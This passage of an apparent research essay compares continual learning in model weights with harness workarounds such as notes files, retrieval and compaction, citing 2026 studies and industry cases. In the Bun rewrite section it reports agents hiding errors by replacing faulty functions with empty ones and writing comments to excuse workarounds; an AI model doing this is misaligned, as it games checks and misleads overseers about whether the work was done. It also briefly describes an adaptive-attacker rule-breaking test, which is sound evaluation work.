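A store can also mislead a model when retrieval works as intended. Suppose the surcharge limit drops from 6% to 5%, and the store holds 400 decisions under the old limit and three under the new one. The harness fetches the ten most similar cases. If all 403 are equally similar and the harness picks among them at random, there is a 93% chance that it fetches none of the three new ones. The assistant will then approve a 5.5% surcharge, because all ten cases it sees were decided under the old limit.

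Dates would let the harness prefer recent decisions, but then one unusual decision last week, such as a favour to a haulier after a flood, could outweigh years of normal practice. Someone has to record whether a new decision replaces the old rule or is an exception to it. Someone also has to check for careless entries, because a search engine retrieves wrong notes as readily as right ones. Embedding search also returns more false matches as the index grows, according to earlier research cited in *With Argus Eyes* (2026).

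Researchers who train weights call a similar problem the trade-off between *stability* (keeping old knowledge) and *plasticity* (remaining able to learn). In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the field of continual learning should now cover harnesses as well as weights. The field traditionally assumed that a model learns in a separate stage before release, and that it stores what it learns in its weights, which are updated by the usual training calculation (gradient descent). Hou and colleagues instead ask of any system when it learns, where it keeps the result and how it makes the update. On this view, continual learning can include a memory that the system writes to after release, a library of skills it has built up, or a set of rules it revises in response to feedback.

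That is a sensible way to organise the research, but moving the learning into files doesn't remove the trade-off. A store that never deletes anything accumulates outdated information, and one that overwrites freely loses information that is still true.

### Summaries of summaries

Compaction loses information, and no improvement in the model can fully prevent this. Belcak and colleagues imagine an agent with a tool that tosses coins. There are 2^*N* possible sequences of *N* tosses but only a limited number of summaries of a given length. Once *N* is large enough, two different sequences must produce the same summary, so the agent can't always say how a particular toss came out.

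Real work is more compressible than coin tosses, but the losses accumulate with repeated summarising. If each summary kept 95% of the details that still mattered, only 36% would be left after twenty rounds. This assumes every detail is equally likely to be lost, whereas a good summary keeps the obviously important ones. OpenAI says compaction may still leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. An omission of this kind also led Claude Code to undo Patel's optimisation.

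Belcak and colleagues propose saving every message and letting the agent search the record. The searchable earlier windows in OpenAI's Codex are based on the same idea. This works perfectly for coin tosses, because the question identifies which toss to look up. It works less well for the optimisation. The reason for the optimisation would still be in the record, but Claude Code would need some sign that there was a reason before looking for it.

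### The cost of rereading everything

A harness could instead keep all the notes and give the model the whole file every time. Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Decoupling Memory from Context*, work out how the reading grows. Suppose each of *N* updates adds *b* tokens and the model reads the whole file after each one. The file ends up *Nb* tokens long, but the total reading is

$$b + 2b + 3b + \cdots + Nb = \frac{bN(N+1)}{2}.$$

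With 1,000 updates of 100 tokens, the final file is 100,000 tokens, which fits easily in a modern context window. By then, the model will have read a total of about 50 million tokens of notes. The table compares that total with a harness that supplies at most 2,500 tokens of notes each time. The costs use OpenAI's standard price for GPT-6 Astra, $10 per million input tokens, and ignore the separate rate for text that the provider has already processed.

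| Updates | Final length | Total reading, whole file | Cost | Total reading, 2,500-token limit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.5 million | $5 | At most 0.25 million | At most $2.50 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 50 million | $500 | At most 2.5 million | At most $25 |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 5 billion | $50,000 | At most 25 million | At most $250 |

The formula describes notes that only grow. Real systems also edit and merge their entries, but Farhat and colleagues found that in their runs of ACE, a system that keeps its lessons in one shared playbook, the prompts grew roughly as predicted.

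Their alternative, *GraphMemory*, stores each lesson separately with a short label and links it to related lessons. For each question, a model reads the labels and picks up to six lessons as starting points. Software then follows the most useful links, no more than two steps from each start, and stops at 12 lessons or 2,500 tokens. The list of labels still grows, so there is no strict limit on how much the model reads, but labels are much shorter than lessons.

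They compared the two systems on two sets of financial questions, FORMULA and FINER. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they capped ACE's file at 80,000 tokens so that it would fit in the context window.

| Task and model | Before any notes | ACE | GraphMemory | Tokens to build the notes (ACE, GraphMemory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORMULA, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 85% | 81% | 131 million, 20 million |
| FORMULA, Qwen3.8-27B | 67–69% | 83% | 84% | 42 million, 8 million |
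| FINER, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 78% | 75% | 327 million, 57 million |
| FINER, Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | Ran out of memory | 77% | Not available, 31 million |

GraphMemory used less than a fifth as many tokens as ACE and usually scored within a few points of it. On FORMULA, notes alone raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points for both systems. On FINER with Claude Haiku, however, GraphMemory used 57 million tokens to build its notes, and its test accuracy did not improve.

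These are early results from two related tasks, with no repeated runs. FORMULA has 200 test questions, so ACE's four-point lead with Claude Haiku amounts to eight questions. GraphMemory also took about 1.8 times as long per question, because it searches before answering.

It has a partial defence against bad entries as well. After each answer, a model judges whether moving from one lesson to the next helped or did harm, and the software ranks the link by

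$$w = \frac{S + 1}{S + F + 2},$$

where *S* is the accumulated evidence of help and *F* of harm. A new link starts at 0.5. After nine clear cases of help, it reaches 0.91, and it then takes nine clear cases of harm to bring it back to 0.5. The formula is good at filtering out links that never worked but slow to demote one that used to work, which is the situation after a rule changes. The model can delete a link immediately if it notices the change. Farhat and colleagues also warn that the ranking doesn't measure cause and effect, and that highly ranked links get more chances to collect evidence.

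### Which limits money can remove

The total amount of rereading grows with the square of the number of updates, so if prices fell tenfold, the same budget would cover only about three times as many updates. Filling a window ten times as large would take a hundred times as much rereading. Still, for a single assistant, rereading the notes in the 50-day estimate would cost about $1,250 at Astra's price, far less than a clerk's wages for the same period. A company with a thousand assistants, each with its own notes, would have more reason to switch to retrieval.

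No one has shown that accuracy must fall as a context window fills. Astra's MRCR scores suggest that developers can largely fix the problem of finding one passage among similar ones, and they might also fix the problem of using scattered evidence.

Summaries are limited in principle, but so is any learner of finite size. Neither a model's weights nor a clerk could hold an endless series of coin tosses, so it would be unfair to count this limit against notes and not against continual learning. Training can also damage what a model has already learned. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which models with up to 10 billion weights absorbed large amounts of new text with almost no damage, provided that developers mixed in a little of the old text. In another study, models with 1 to 7 billion weights lost knowledge and reasoning ability as fine-tuning went on, and the larger ones lost more.

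The theorem about embeddings is also a limit in principle, but developers can usually avoid it by adding keyword search or having a model read more candidates. The memo about the Humber site is a more serious problem for retrieval, because lower token prices don't help a model identify what to search for. Reading the entire file with every invoice would put the memo in front of the model, but by the estimate from Patel's reading rate, six months of text would fill nearly three of today's context windows. The model would process fewer tokens if it read each memo as it arrived and, for this one, added a line to its notes on Hull deliveries. That would work only if the model could predict which invoices the memo will affect.

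## What happens when the task or the facts are new

The memo about the Humber site adds a new fact to a job that otherwise stays the same. Other changes require a new combination of known skills. For example, a haulier might start billing in euros for a contract that spans the day the surcharge limit changed. The assistant can convert currencies and apply a limit, but no past invoice shows it how to combine them. A third kind of change requires a new skill. The company might want the assistant to tell genuine delivery stamps from forged ones by eye, which it may be unable to do however much anyone tells it. A workaround that works well for one of these changes may fail on another.

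Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, give the model the relevant document to help tell whether it lacks information or ability. If it then does well, it was only missing information, which they call a memory failure. If it still does badly, it may lack the ability, although a badly written document would produce the same result.

### Backward and forward transfer

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines continual learning as becoming more competent as the world changes. It updates a model in *n* stages and tests it on the questions for every stage each time. Let $a_{i,j}$ be the model's accuracy on stage *j* after it has learned stage *i*, with *i* = 0 for the model before any update. Then

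$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{(a_{n,1} - a_{1,1}) + \cdots + (a_{n,n-1} - a_{n-1,n-1})}{n-1},$$

$$\text{forward transfer} = \frac{(a_{1,2} - a_{0,2}) + \cdots + (a_{n-1,n} - a_{0,n})}{n-1}.$$

Here are made-up scores for an assistant that learns three kinds of invoice in turn:

| | Haulage | Catering | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any learning | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| After haulage | 80% | 50% | 30% |
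| After catering | 60% | 85% | 45% |
| After legal | 50% | 70% | 90% |

Backward transfer compares each earlier subject's final score with its score just after the assistant learned it. Haulage falls from 80% to 50% and catering from 85% to 70%, so the average is −22.5 points. Forward transfer measures how much the assistant has improved on a subject just before learning it. Catering has gained 10 points by then and legal 15, so the average is +12.5 points. This assistant forgets a lot, but its experience also makes it better at subjects it hasn't learned yet.

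The formulas apply to any kind of update, so the paper can test workarounds and training the same way. It compares eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights. The model had to answer without reasoning first.

| Methods | What changes |
|---|---|
| GEPA, ACE | A prompt (GEPA) or a playbook of lessons (ACE) that the model reads |
| SFT, SDFT | The weights, through training on correct answers; SDFT also holds the model close to its previous self |
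| GRPO, SDPO | The weights, through training on scored attempts |
| Cartridges, In-place TTT | A small trained memory loaded before each question (Cartridges), or temporary changes to some weights (In-place TTT) |

### Facts that change

One test uses versions of Wikipedia from four dates between November 2025 and February 2026. In each of three stages, the model learns from 500 facts that changed between two of the dates. The researchers then test it on 50 changed facts and 50 that stayed the same.

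GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt and keeps the versions that score best, learned the changed facts best. Its score on them reached 0.24 out of 1 in the last stage, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO gained 1.6 points on average without a similar loss.

Much of this damage seems to come from the test itself. Wikipedia editors often reformat an entry or reorder a list, and the test counted such edits as new facts. The paper gives São Paulo being twinned with Buenos Aires as an example of a changed fact, though a city can have many twins. In an appendix, the researchers filtered out doubtful changes and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. SDFT then no longer harmed performance on the unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones either. Only GRPO and SDPO did,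 scoring about 0.22 compared with 0.17 for the original model.

None of the eight methods uses retrieval. A search engine with access to the current Wikipedia would presumably answer most of these questions, because each one names its subject. The paper's conclusion that prompt-based methods are insufficient in most settings therefore applies to prompts and playbooks, and is little evidence about retrieval. Retrieval is probably still the best workaround for isolated facts that a question points to directly, as long as someone removes the old versions or marks them with dates.

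### Writing facts into the weights

The native route can also fail. O'Neill and colleagues invented facts, most of which contradict what a model has already learned, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. In one experiment, they trained a model on twenty facts in succession. Accuracy on the earlier facts was lowest (1%) when each training run repeated a single statement, and highest (46%) when each run used 24 varied examples. The original model scored 91% when the relevant fact was in its prompt.

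The 46% and the 91% are not directly comparable because the 46% comes from strict grading and the 91% from lenient grading. For example, one question asks whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Lenient grading accepts the answer that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, while strict grading requires the conclusion that the vessel would melt. The paper's appendices allow a fairer comparison on questions that require the model to apply the fact or combine it with other knowledge.

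| Where the fact is | Questions | Grading | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original model's prompt | Mixed | Lenient | 91% |
| In the prompt, after twenty training runs | Applying or combining | Strict | 77% |
| In the weights, after twenty training runs | Applying or combining | Strict | 46% |

By the same standard, the prompt leads by about 32 points instead of 45. That is still a big lead, but the researchers supplied exactly the right fact each time, whereas a deployed system would have to find it.

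Training also made the model worse at unrelated tasks. Its accuracy on 100 unrelated questions, mostly in mathematics and general knowledge, fell from 81% to 62% over the twenty runs with varied examples. A company can delete an unhelpful notes file, but it would have to go back to an older copy of the model to undo the damage from training.

In another experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more. When they taught the later ten with varied examples, the model could still answer 44% to 48% of questions about the first fact, compared with 8% to 9% when they used repetition. Each range covers both ways of teaching the first fact, a choice that hardly affected whether the model remembered it. A company could therefore use varied examples to teach a model its 6% rule, and the model could still forget the rule after repetitive training on parking charges.

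The model may still retain part of the forgotten facts. Training on a fact raised the probability that the model assigned to the sentence stating it. Among facts that the model had learned by repetition but could no longer answer any question about, a median of 69% of that increase remained. Most of the wrong answers contained material from later facts, so later training may be blocking access to earlier facts.

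### Rehearsing old lessons

Zhang and colleagues got much better retention. In their method, the model reads a document, writes questions that might come up later, and answers them with the document in view. The researchers then train a small number of added weights so that the model gives the same answers without the document. When they train it on the next document, they also include questions from earlier ones.

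They measure how much of the document's benefit survives:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{original score}}{\text{original model's score with the document} - \text{original score}}.$$

After 50 changed facts in sequence, a model with 14 billion weights had recovered 88.9% of the benefit and kept 99.8% of its performance on other material. The best competing method recovered 28.5%. The 88.9% is a share of a gain, so it isn't comparable with the 46% accuracy in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment.

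With rehearsal, accuracy on the first 25 facts stayed above 96% after the model learned 25 more. Without it, accuracy fell to 40.5% in one version of the method and 8.0% in another, even though both versions froze the weights that held the earlier facts. The frozen weights still take part in every calculation, but the newer weights can change the result.

The finished model can answer without the old questions, but the training system has to store them, so learning in the weights depends on an outside file that someone has to maintain. The 50 facts also didn't conflict with each other, so the test never required the model to replace a fact it had learned. If the surcharge limit dropped from 6% to 5%, rehearsing last year's questions could reinforce the old limit unless someone removed them.

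### Using a new fact with old knowledge

Defenders of native learning expect knowledge in the weights to combine more freely with everything else the model knows, but the evidence so far is disappointing. In the 50-fact test, the model answered 95.3% of direct questions correctly but only 49.4% of questions that required a further inference. With the other version of the method, it answered 30.7% of the inference questions correctly. Most of this gap was there immediately after training, so forgetting can't be the main cause. O'Neill and colleagues' model also used facts better when they were in its prompt than when they were in its weights.

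Zhang and colleagues suggest that knowledge in the weights might still help when its relevance becomes clear only partway through the reasoning, but they don't settle the question. The Humber memo is one such case. In their tests, the question itself makes the fact relevant, so the results can't show whether a model that had learned the memo would recall it when a delivery to Hull came up.

Notes work better when a new task combines familiar actions. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests chains of tasks in Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to an email. A mistake in one step spoils the next. The ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-weight Qwen model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-weight model's success from zero to 40%. Both methods beat the unaided model at every length, though the fine-tuned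 model completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

This isn't a direct comparison of notes and weights, because the two methods used models of different sizes and the fine-tuned model learned from recordings of larger models instead of its own mistakes. The researchers also held out no chains when they built the playbook, so some of its lessons may have come from the chains they tested it on.

#### Forgetting with frozen weights

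Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo (2026), in *Continual Learning Without Continual Training*, tried a purer version of the workaround on images. They trained a small model to recognise strokes and other features in handwritten letters, then froze it. The frozen model had to learn digits from five stored examples of each. This task should suit the model, because a digit is largely a new combination of known strokes. They also trained a separate model to find tuberculosis in chest X-rays.

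| Test | Frozen model with stored examples | Most accurate rival that updates weights |
|---|---|---|
| Digits arriving two at a time | 79.4% | 74.9% |
| Digits at five angles | 78.9% | 95.8% |
| X-rays from four hospitals | 74.9% | 81.4% |

The competing methods trained on all the images from each stage, so the frozen model did well to compete with so few examples. In the paper's table, a competing method that updates weights forgot slightly less than the frozen model on two of the three tests, although the paper claims that the frozen model forgot least in every setting.

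More surprisingly, the frozen model could forget badly. In one run, its accuracy on 2s and 3s fell from 80% to 56% when 6s and 7s arrived. Of the 108 images it now got wrong, 92 were 2s that it mistook for 7s. Many of these 2s had the same features as a letter z, and so did most of the stored 7s. The weights were unchanged, but the new examples competed with the old ones. An accounts assistant that relies on stored cases could have the same problem if parking fees began to appear on invoices in much the same form as fuel surcharges.

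### One prompt for three kinds of work

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* also moves its model through three unrelated subjects: using software tools, answering questions about company finances, and biology. GEPA's performance on the finance questions rose by almost 40% while it optimised the prompt for them, then lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. ACE's playbook was only slightly more stable. SDFT was the only method to finish at or above its starting score in all three subjects.

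Most of this seemingly serious failure of prompts comes from making one prompt serve all three subjects. A company would save the finance prompt and load it again for finance work, just as it could load an adapter. It would lose nothing as long as the harness could identify the subject, which is easy for finance and biology but harder for two departments with overlapping habits.

Scoring may also have exaggerated the drop. Each subject required its own answer format, and a correct answer in the wrong format received no marks. A prompt rewritten during the biology stage could therefore have lost marks in finance without losing any financial knowledge.

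The 40% gain isn't evidence of a new skill either. GEPA never changed the model's weights, so the prompt must have helped the model use abilities it already had.

### Skills that examples fail to convey

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that some learning requires changing the weights. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B a set of complicated rules to obey while another model tried to talk it into breaking them, adapting its attacks as Qwen3-8B improved. They used five groups of twenty scenarios. Their system trained an adapter in the background on the conversations so far, while an in-context version received examples from earlier scenarios in its prompt.

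| | No learning | Examples in the prompt | Best weight-update method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success over all groups at the end | 27.2% | 24.1% | 75.2% |
| Success on groups not yet met | Not given | 28.3% | 61.2% |
| Points lost on earlier groups | Not given | 8.9 | 4.2 |

The middle row is the most informative because the final score includes scenarios the model had trained on. The middle row gives a plain success rate, while forward transfer, as defined above, subtracts the original score. Subtracting that score, roughly 27 points, leaves a gain of about 34 points for the trained model and about 1 point for the model given examples.

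Patel would expect this result, since reading about earlier pupils' mistakes did little and practice did a lot. But it comes from one small model on one task, and Fallah and colleagues were testing their own system. They also didn't try a playbook summarizing how the attacks work, which might have helped more than the raw examples.

Other comparisons are less one-sided. On a text game about household chores, Zhang and colleagues' trained models did better than the original model with a summary of past experience in its prompt. But the trained models had also learned from recordings of successful games, which the summary could only describe. On customer-service tasks, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, succeeded 60.3% of the time by itself and 64.7% with the notes. After training, it scored 62.0% with one version of the method and 56.3% with the other, which is lower than its score before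 training.

Some skills may depend on patterns too faint to write down. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests predictions of whether a company's share price rose or fell in the 30 days after its annual report, with reports from 2015 to 2020 presented in chronological order. GEPA filled its prompt with generic financial advice and got worse at predicting later years. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, but that final figure covers only the 50 test reports from 2020, so it represents about 31 correct answers. Random guessing would get at least that many right about one time in seventeen.

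### Harnesses on games their builders hadn't seen

Unlike a prompt or a notes file, which can change during the job, a pipeline stays as its engineers left it. The ARC Prize Foundation tested how this affects new tasks when it prepared its puzzle games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers hadn't seen. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on one of these unseen games but left it at 0% on another.

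In the foundation's own example, the harness transferred almost perfectly to one unseen game and not at all to the other. This only partly supports the foundation's conclusion that performance on games a harness was built for doesn't translate to unseen ones. Anyone relying on such a harness can't tell in advance which kind of game they have. This earlier test is better evidence about the harness alone than the Prime Agent harness's collapse in the foundation's competition, where the model and hardware had also changed.

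*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two ways preparation can make scores misleading. *Task-specific overfitting* means preparing for particular games and scoring well on them. *Domain-specific overfitting* means preparing for this style of game in general. Keeping some games hidden guards only against task-specific overfitting, since the hidden games have the same grid and kinds of action.

#### When a model is the engineer

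In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models build the harness. Each model wrote one from scratch, received its scores and logs from five public games, and could revise the whole program twice. Every version then played twenty other public games that had no influence on the revisions. The study covers 27 attempts by models from seven families.

The first versions scored about the same on both sets, 26.1 on the five games and 24.5 on the twenty. Two revisions added 8.4 points on the five but only 2.8 on the twenty (margin of error −1.4 to 7.4). So the models tended to fix the games they had seen, as human engineers do. The average score rose on 13 of the twenty games and fell on seven.

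Individual results varied widely around the averages, in both directions. In repeated tests on the unseen games, one revised harness gained about 31 points and another lost about 17. The models could have kept the old version, but they revised it every time. Choosing whichever version did best on the five games would have raised the gain on the unseen games to 4.5 points, with a margin of error that excluded zero. The researchers came up with this rule after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data. If it works there too, part of the problem is that the models are poor at judging when to leave working software alone.

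Two revisions may also be too few. Lehmann and Vahdati cite a project called RRSI in which improvements did carry over, after 20 to 40 rounds with explicit limits on which changes to accept. More rounds alone don't guarantee that improvements will carry over, though. Another system they cite completed 39 of 40 planned updates while its success on test tasks fell by 14.5 percentage points.

A harness that keeps changing during the new game has a better record. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports clear benefits on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from letting a model revise its memory, tools and skills as it plays. According to Lehmann and Vahdati, the same study found little average improvement on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, when the model was tested on tasks held back from the revision process.

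The design of the games helps explain the difference. *VISTA* (2026), which describes the harness used in those tests, points out that the levels of a game share basic mechanics and add new ones as they go. A lesson from level two is therefore likely to be useful in level three, which is much less new than a different game. Most jobs are more like a new level than a new game. Next month's invoices, for example, have a lot in common with this month's. A harness that the assistant keeps revising could do well on invoices and still be of little use when the company moves it to payroll.

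### From small models to the largest

Most of the evidence on prompts and weights comes from models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the results for prompts and notes probably understate what the leading models can do. Writing a good lesson and knowing when to apply it both take skill, and Qwen3-8B had to answer without reasoning. A stronger model might have kept the finance advice under its own heading when the biology questions began. The failure of examples in the prompt against an adaptive attacker is the result most worth retesting on a large model, because so much of the case for training depends on it.

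Whether large models forget less when their weights change is less clear. Zhang and colleagues taught models with up to 120 billion weights to use 15 recently released software libraries. GPT-OSS-20B recovered 91% to 93% of the benefit of reading the documentation when it learned one library at a time, but only 45% to 59% when it learned all 15 together. The 120-billion-weight version dropped much less, from 82–85% to 73–80%. That is encouraging, but the comparison covers only two models, and earlier studies of size and forgetting had conflicting results. The run of 50 successive facts used only the 14-billion-weight model, so it can't show whether size matters.

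Small models don't explain the weak transfer of self-built harnesses. When Lehmann and Vahdati excluded the three groups with scores near zero, the average gain on unseen games rose from 2.8 to 4.8 points, but the gap between seen and unseen games also grew from 5.6 to 8.5 points. More capable models improved their harnesses more, but most of the extra improvement was on games they had already played.

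## Whether workarounds have been enough in paid work so far

Most of those tests used small models and short jobs, but companies have spent months using the leading models for real work. They nearly always use them with fixed weights inside a harness, so their experience is a rough test of whether workarounds are enough. It is rough because a disappointing result could mean that the model can't learn the job, that the company is slow to adopt the model, that people can't check its work fast enough, or that the harness is poor.

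### What each side should expect

Both sides expect AI to be useful. Amodei thinks models could earn trillions of dollars without continual learning, and Patel never claimed such models would earn nothing. Neither side forecast the results below, but their arguments imply different things about some of them.

| | If notes and context are enough | If models must learn on the job |
|---|---|---|
| The same model after six months in a job | Needs less help as its notes improve | Needs about as much help as at the start |
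| Work that depends on unwritten local knowledge | Improves once someone records the knowledge | Improves little |
| Time people spend instructing and correcting | Shrinks to a small part of the job | Stays a large part of the job |
| Jobs outside software | Catch up as companies keep better records | Stay well behind |

Substantial economic value is also a much lower bar than transformation. A convenient threshold for transformation is a quarter of white-collar work, because Patel and a defender of building skills one at a time guessed on opposite sides of it. Reaching that threshold means that employers could get the same work done with 25% fewer white-collar staff, whether or not they dismiss anyone. Averaged over all white-collar jobs, the remaining workers would have to produce about 1.33 times as much each (1/0.75).

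### Eleven days instead of a year

Bun runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and Claude Code is built on it. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Sumner, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes supervising about 50 agent workflows that translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The tokens cost around $165,000 at list prices.

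Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a second file. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated all 1,448. Two more copies reviewed each translation, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. None of the code worked at first. Further workflows fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then worked through the failing tests until all of them passed.

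When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the instructions instead of the code. At one point the agents were getting rid of errors by replacing faulty functions with empty ones, and writing long comments to excuse their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Patel's saxophone teacher does something very similar. The method worked for Bun, probably because Claude already had the skill it needed. It knew both languages and only lacked information about this project.

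Bun was also an unusually good candidate. The old program defined the correct behaviour in every case, and on Linux the test suite makes almost 1.4 million checks. There is nothing comparable for checking a podcast edit. Sumner also had to spend most of the 11 days monitoring the harness's workflows and having Claude adjust them, though that is still very little compared with three years of engineers' time.

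Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a pre-release model, so one should treat his estimate of a year with some caution. The result is easier to verify. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code. The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed, mostly where code looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Better checks might have caught these translation slips, so they are poor evidence that the model needed to learn the job.

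### A company that set out to double its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a more ordinary case, a mid-sized software company, for 28 months. In June 2025 its technology chief announced that AI should double engineering productivity within a year, measured by the number of *pull requests* (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they go in) the company accepted per engineer. Developers could use commercial AI tools without a spending limit, so slow purchasing can't explain much here.

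The researchers had records for 802 developers and calculated their main results from the 564 who were active in at least three months. Average pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, they estimated that AI increased output by a factor of 1.46.

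Even the 1.46 figure is uncertain. The average gain over all the months in which people used AI ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method, and the lowest estimates weren't significant at the usual 5% level. He and his colleagues think the methods behind those estimates understate an effect that grows over time. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have reached the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

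#### Who was learning?

Most of the gain came after the developers' first month with AI. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using it and then kept rising. A separate month-by-month estimate puts output at 1.51 times the baseline after three months, 1.55 times after six and 1.99 times after nine.

Defenders of notes would expect a pattern like this, but several things could have produced it. The developers may have become better at delegating or written better prompts and notes files. Anthropic also released three stronger models during the study. He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the new models from that of accumulated use, but a fake release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Productive developers also build up more AI use because they produce more. If the developers did most of the learning, Patel's complaint stands,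 because the assistant they learned to work around is still forgetful.

The results for old and new code fit Patel's view somewhat better. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. Old code probably contains the most unwritten local knowledge. However, the newer repositories also use more modern technology, which models may handle better.

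The extra code doubled the review load per reviewer, and the company coped mostly by handing checks to software. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The rate at which developers reversed changes didn't go up, so there was no sudden collapse in quality. Slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain, wouldn't show up in that rate.

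### From more code to more software

Turning a pull request into a product takes more work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain remains at each stage. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI today probably use it privately.

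| Stage | Output after adopting every generation of AI tool, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. He and colleagues measured at the pull request stage, where most of the gain in commits remains, so the amount of software their company shipped may have fallen well short of doubling.

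Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by human work at the later stages. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with two equally important inputs, let *x* be the multiple by which AI raises the first input and *h* the multiple for human effort. Output is then

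$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}x^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}h^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If human effort stays the same (*h* = 1), doubling the AI input raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. Even an unlimited supply would raise output by no more than 26%. On these assumptions, a company that already has plenty of AI-written code gains almost nothing from more of it until people can do their part faster.

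Slow adoption can't explain the gap between 180% and 30%, because both figures are for developers who had adopted the tools. Whether the models' inability to learn from experience explains it depends on what people at the later stages are doing, which the elasticity doesn't show. A model that learned would relieve reviewers who spend their time correcting its repeated mistakes, but it might not help much if they are deciding what customers want.

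Release counts can miss increases in output, because a team that publishes an update every month will still publish twelve a year if each contains twice as many improvements. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people have only so much time for new apps. The data exclude software that companies write for their own use, which may be where much of the benefit is.

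### Steering agents at OpenAI

OpenAI is an especially willing user of AI. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), the median member of its research organisation, ranked by agent use, was using over $600 of AI a day at list prices by mid-August. The company says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

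Over the preceding six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This counts against the view that current harnesses can already replace a researcher. It is weaker evidence about learning, because researchers may have stepped in to supply local knowledge, correct a careless error or say that they had changed their minds, as they also do with human interns. To bear on the dispute over learning, the data would have to show whether researchers intervene less often once an agent has notes from similar tasks.

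A smaller finding in the same post favours the defenders of notes. OpenAI's staff report that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's internal research systems. Fewer people now ask for help in one of the main support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours. A new employee learns over months how a company's systems break, and the agents seem to manage much of this by reading the material available. The evidence is partly anecdotal, though, and if OpenAI trains its models on its own code, some of that knowledge could be in the weights.

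### Comparing an agent's first month with its sixth

The studies above follow developers, companies and tasks, but the dispute is about what happens to an agent that stays in one job. To test this directly, researchers would give several similar teams the same model and leave it unchanged for six months. Half of the teams would keep their notes files, and the other half would have theirs wiped every month. The researchers would measure how many minutes of help the agent needed per task.

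If the agent needed less help only where the notes survived, the notes would be serving as a substitute for learning. If the need for help fell equally in both groups, the people would probably have learned how to use the agent. If it fell in neither, Patel would be right about that job.

The researchers would also have to count the time people spend on the notes. Suppose an AI accounts assistant processes 1,000 invoices a month, and better notes cut the time a clerk spends helping it from 2 minutes an invoice to 30 seconds. That saves 25 hours a month. If someone spends 30 hours a month correcting and reorganising the notes, the department loses five hours a month overall, even though the agent's record shows steady improvement. Sumner's account gives some idea of how much time this work takes on a single project. He could throw the porting guide away afterwards, but notes for a permanent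 job need upkeep for as long as the rules keep changing.

### What customers pay

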